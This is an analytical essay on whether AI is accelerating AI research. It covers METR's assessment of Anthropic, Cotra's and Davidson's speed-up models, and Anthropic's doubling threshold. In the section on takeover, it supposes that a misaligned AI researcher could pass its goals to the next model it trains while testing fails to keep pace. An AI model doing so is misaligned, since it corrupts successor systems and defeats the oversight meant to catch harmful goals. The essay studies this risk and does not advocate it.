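OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to follow it with an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. It also expects the overall pace of research to rise less than the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

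Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output. In a simple version of this argument, coding accounts for a third of the value of research, so eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Agents may write longer code than people would, so eight times as many lines may represent less than eight times as much work.

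### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 measured progress itself, which is more directly relevant to the argument about self-improvement. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that a small METR team spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

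The team's main public measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the combined figure less informative.

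METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in public benchmarks to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress even if people do all the research that produces it.

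Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not necessarily resolve the question. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Some public evidence supports the estimate of a doubling, but readers mostly have to trust METR on the attribution to AI.

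Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose 2025 forecast used METR's horizons, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

### An index instead of a horizon

METR based this public estimate on an index instead of its own time horizons. By February 2026, its task suite had almost run out of sufficiently hard tasks, so it could hardly have compared Anthropic's newest models with one another. An index that combines many benchmarks can still measure progress when some of them become too easy, although Anthropic's benchmarks are also approaching that point. OpenAI tracks its own version of the same index.

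METR's published horizons don't clearly show the acceleration. If horizons had followed the AECI, their doubling time should have roughly halved after October 2025, but for models released since 2024, METR's November estimate of the doubling time was longer than its January estimate. The harder tasks used in November may hide some of the growth. Horizons also cover public models from many companies, for which METR's index estimate was 1.4 instead of 1.9.

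The estimated acceleration also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump a poor explanation. An evaluator who tests only released models may therefore detect an acceleration only some time after it starts, whichever scale they use.

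Task length is thus a poor gauge of whether research is accelerating, at least with the present tasks. The index has a different weakness because, like an exam score, it can't measure the difficulty of a break-in. Equal steps on the index also may not represent equal gains in ability, so a doubling of its growth rate doesn't necessarily mean that real-world ability is growing twice as fast.

### How much faster the researchers must be

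A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research, according to Cotra. Her calculation has three parts.

Capabilities improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Automating AI research speeds up only algorithmic progress. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for total progress to become twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

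Finding better algorithms takes compute as well as labour, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra uses a standard economic model and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour if compute stays the same. A two- to threefold speed-up would then require four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her estimate to about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed. Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but the 2025 trial is a good reason not to rely on such reports.

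The squaring makes the estimate very sensitive to METR's figure. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With an even split between algorithms and compute, those figures imply that AI has sped up the labour of Anthropic's researchers by a factor of about 2.6 or 25, before any allowance for harder ideas.

If the tenfold figure is right, Anthropic has roughly reached the speed-up that METR had thought a model at its 20-hour mark couldn't provide. Extending Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the recent pace gives about 56 hours by October 2026 on the scale of the older tasks, which is only 1.5 doublings above 20 hours. At that pace, models would have passed the 20-hour mark only about five months before Anthropic reached the speed-up.

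METR had expected a speed-up this large to require AI that did nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. Yet in its November assessment, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". Either Cotra's estimate is too high, or people who direct many agents can work extremely fast before any agent works independently. METR (2026) had raised the second possibility in May, when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much research could accelerate before full automation. A test of what one agent can finish alone would give little warning of such an acceleration.

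### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's warning threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace of progress. In August 2026, its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two but described exceeding two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

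Reasonable analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful. When a quantity this uncertain has a precise threshold, a company can end up on either side of it by choosing among defensible methods.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment, published a few days later, that Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

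Either an expected or an observed doubling counts, so the company could meet its threshold without agreeing with Cotra about the present. A forecast can also give earlier warning than an observation, but the company makes the forecast itself, from data that outsiders mostly can't see.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from METR's findings. He thinks the findings strongly support the first, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He changed his mind only moderately about the second, that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

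The acceleration can sustain itself only if better AI leads to still better AI in less and less time, even without extra compute. Davidson divides this loop into three stages.

- Better models do more research. He now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in the capability index brought a large rise in useful labour.
- More labour raises the total research effort. Experiments also need compute, so extra labour might achieve little. He thinks this effect is stronger than he had believed, but that compute could still become a bottleneck.
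- More effort produces better models. He made only a small update here, because some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came from progress being easier than people had expected.

Whether the loop accelerates depends on all three stages together. If each new model quadruples research labour, total effort doubles on Cotra's square-root assumption. If each equally large improvement also needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, so improvements would come after 12, 9 and just under 7 months. A modest change in one stage can turn this acceleration into a gradual slowdown. If each new model only doubled the labour, effort would rise by a factor of 1.4, and the wait would lengthen from 12 months to almost 13.

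The debate about compute is over what happens when labour grows much faster than the number of computers. On the strictest view, research can't speed up at all unless labour and compute both grow faster. Davidson argues that METR's findings rule this out, since progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. They don't rule out a less strict view, on which extra labour can speed up research only to a limit. For example, if a year-long project consists of eight months of people's work and four months of running experiments, faster researchers can shorten only the eight months, so the project can never go more than three times as fast.

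| Speed-up of researchers | Faster algorithmic progress, square-root assumption | Faster algorithmic progress, fixed experiment time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3 times |

At a tenfold speed-up, both assumptions give roughly what Cotra thinks Anthropic has achieved, so METR's evidence hardly distinguishes between them. Their results diverge only later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against a limit as close as the one in the last column, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

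Some algorithms may also work only at a scale that nobody has tried. If researchers can't discover the next important method until they can train a model ten times larger, extra labour won't help them find it sooner. Davidson considers this possible, though he counts METR's finding about bottlenecks as evidence against it.

Research judgment raises a similar problem. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, such as choosing which results to trust, at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times faster, however good the agents are at everything else. Models did worse than METR's researchers on the judgment tasks from November, although they had improved over the year. A time horizon doesn't measure this skill well, because choosing the right experiment may take an expert only ten minutes.

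Running many small experiments can partly make up for poor judgment. A system that picks ideas almost at random can still make progress if it can test a thousand of them overnight, but it can't test that many when each test needs a large training run. The two objections therefore reinforce each other, since judgment matters most for the experiments that use the most compute.

### From faster research to systems capable of takeover

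This route could be dangerous even without a self-sustaining acceleration. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even then, and he thinks society couldn't cope with that. If horizons grew two to three times as fast as they do now, they would go from 27 hours to a working year in 7 to 11 months instead of 22.

But that calculation concerns technical tasks with checkable answers. The doubling in METR's assessment also applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely performance on them tracks broader ability. AI's hacking ability would probably improve much sooner than its ability to win an official's trust, for the reasons given earlier.

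Faster research does not give a system a harmful goal, but it may make such a goal harder to find. If a company releases a model every six months and tests each one for three months, doubling the pace of releases would leave no time for anything but testing unless testing sped up too. OpenAI hopes testing will speed up, because an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. This would help most with safety work that a computer can check. However, a misaligned AI researcher would be well placed to pass on its goals, since its work would include training the next model.

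The step from faster progress to takeover is therefore the least tested part of the argument. The evidence that AI speeds up research is much better than the evidence about which abilities that research will improve or whether safety work will keep up.

### Whether any horizon marks the turning point

Nobody has found a time horizon at which self-improvement starts to accelerate AI progress, and there may be no such number, because the strength of the feedback depends on the whole research process and not only on what the model can do. Two companies could use the same model, and only the one with enough computers to test its ideas might see progress accelerate. A company might also see this acceleration early, while good ideas are plentiful, and lose it as they run out.

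Forecasters' estimates of the task length needed to automate AI research have changed a lot. In 2023, Kokotajlo expected the process to become explosive soon after AI could do nearly every intellectual task of about half an hour. In April 2026, he thought that an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of a year on METR's scale. By November, he expected an AI that could replace whole research teams in 2027, when the trend would give an 80% horizon of only a small fraction of a year. The scales differ, but no estimate has stayed stable long enough to serve as a warning threshold.

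When the best models managed tasks of only a few minutes, their short horizon could rule out automated research. That argument no longer works for systems that can do several days of engineering.

A better sign of self-improvement would be a series of equal gains in capability, each arriving sooner than the last, while compute grew at its old rate. METR has found one increase in the rate of progress, at one company. That rate could stay at twice its old level for years, or it could double again. Telling these two cases apart would take at least one more period of measurement, which might last only a few months if the feedback is strong.
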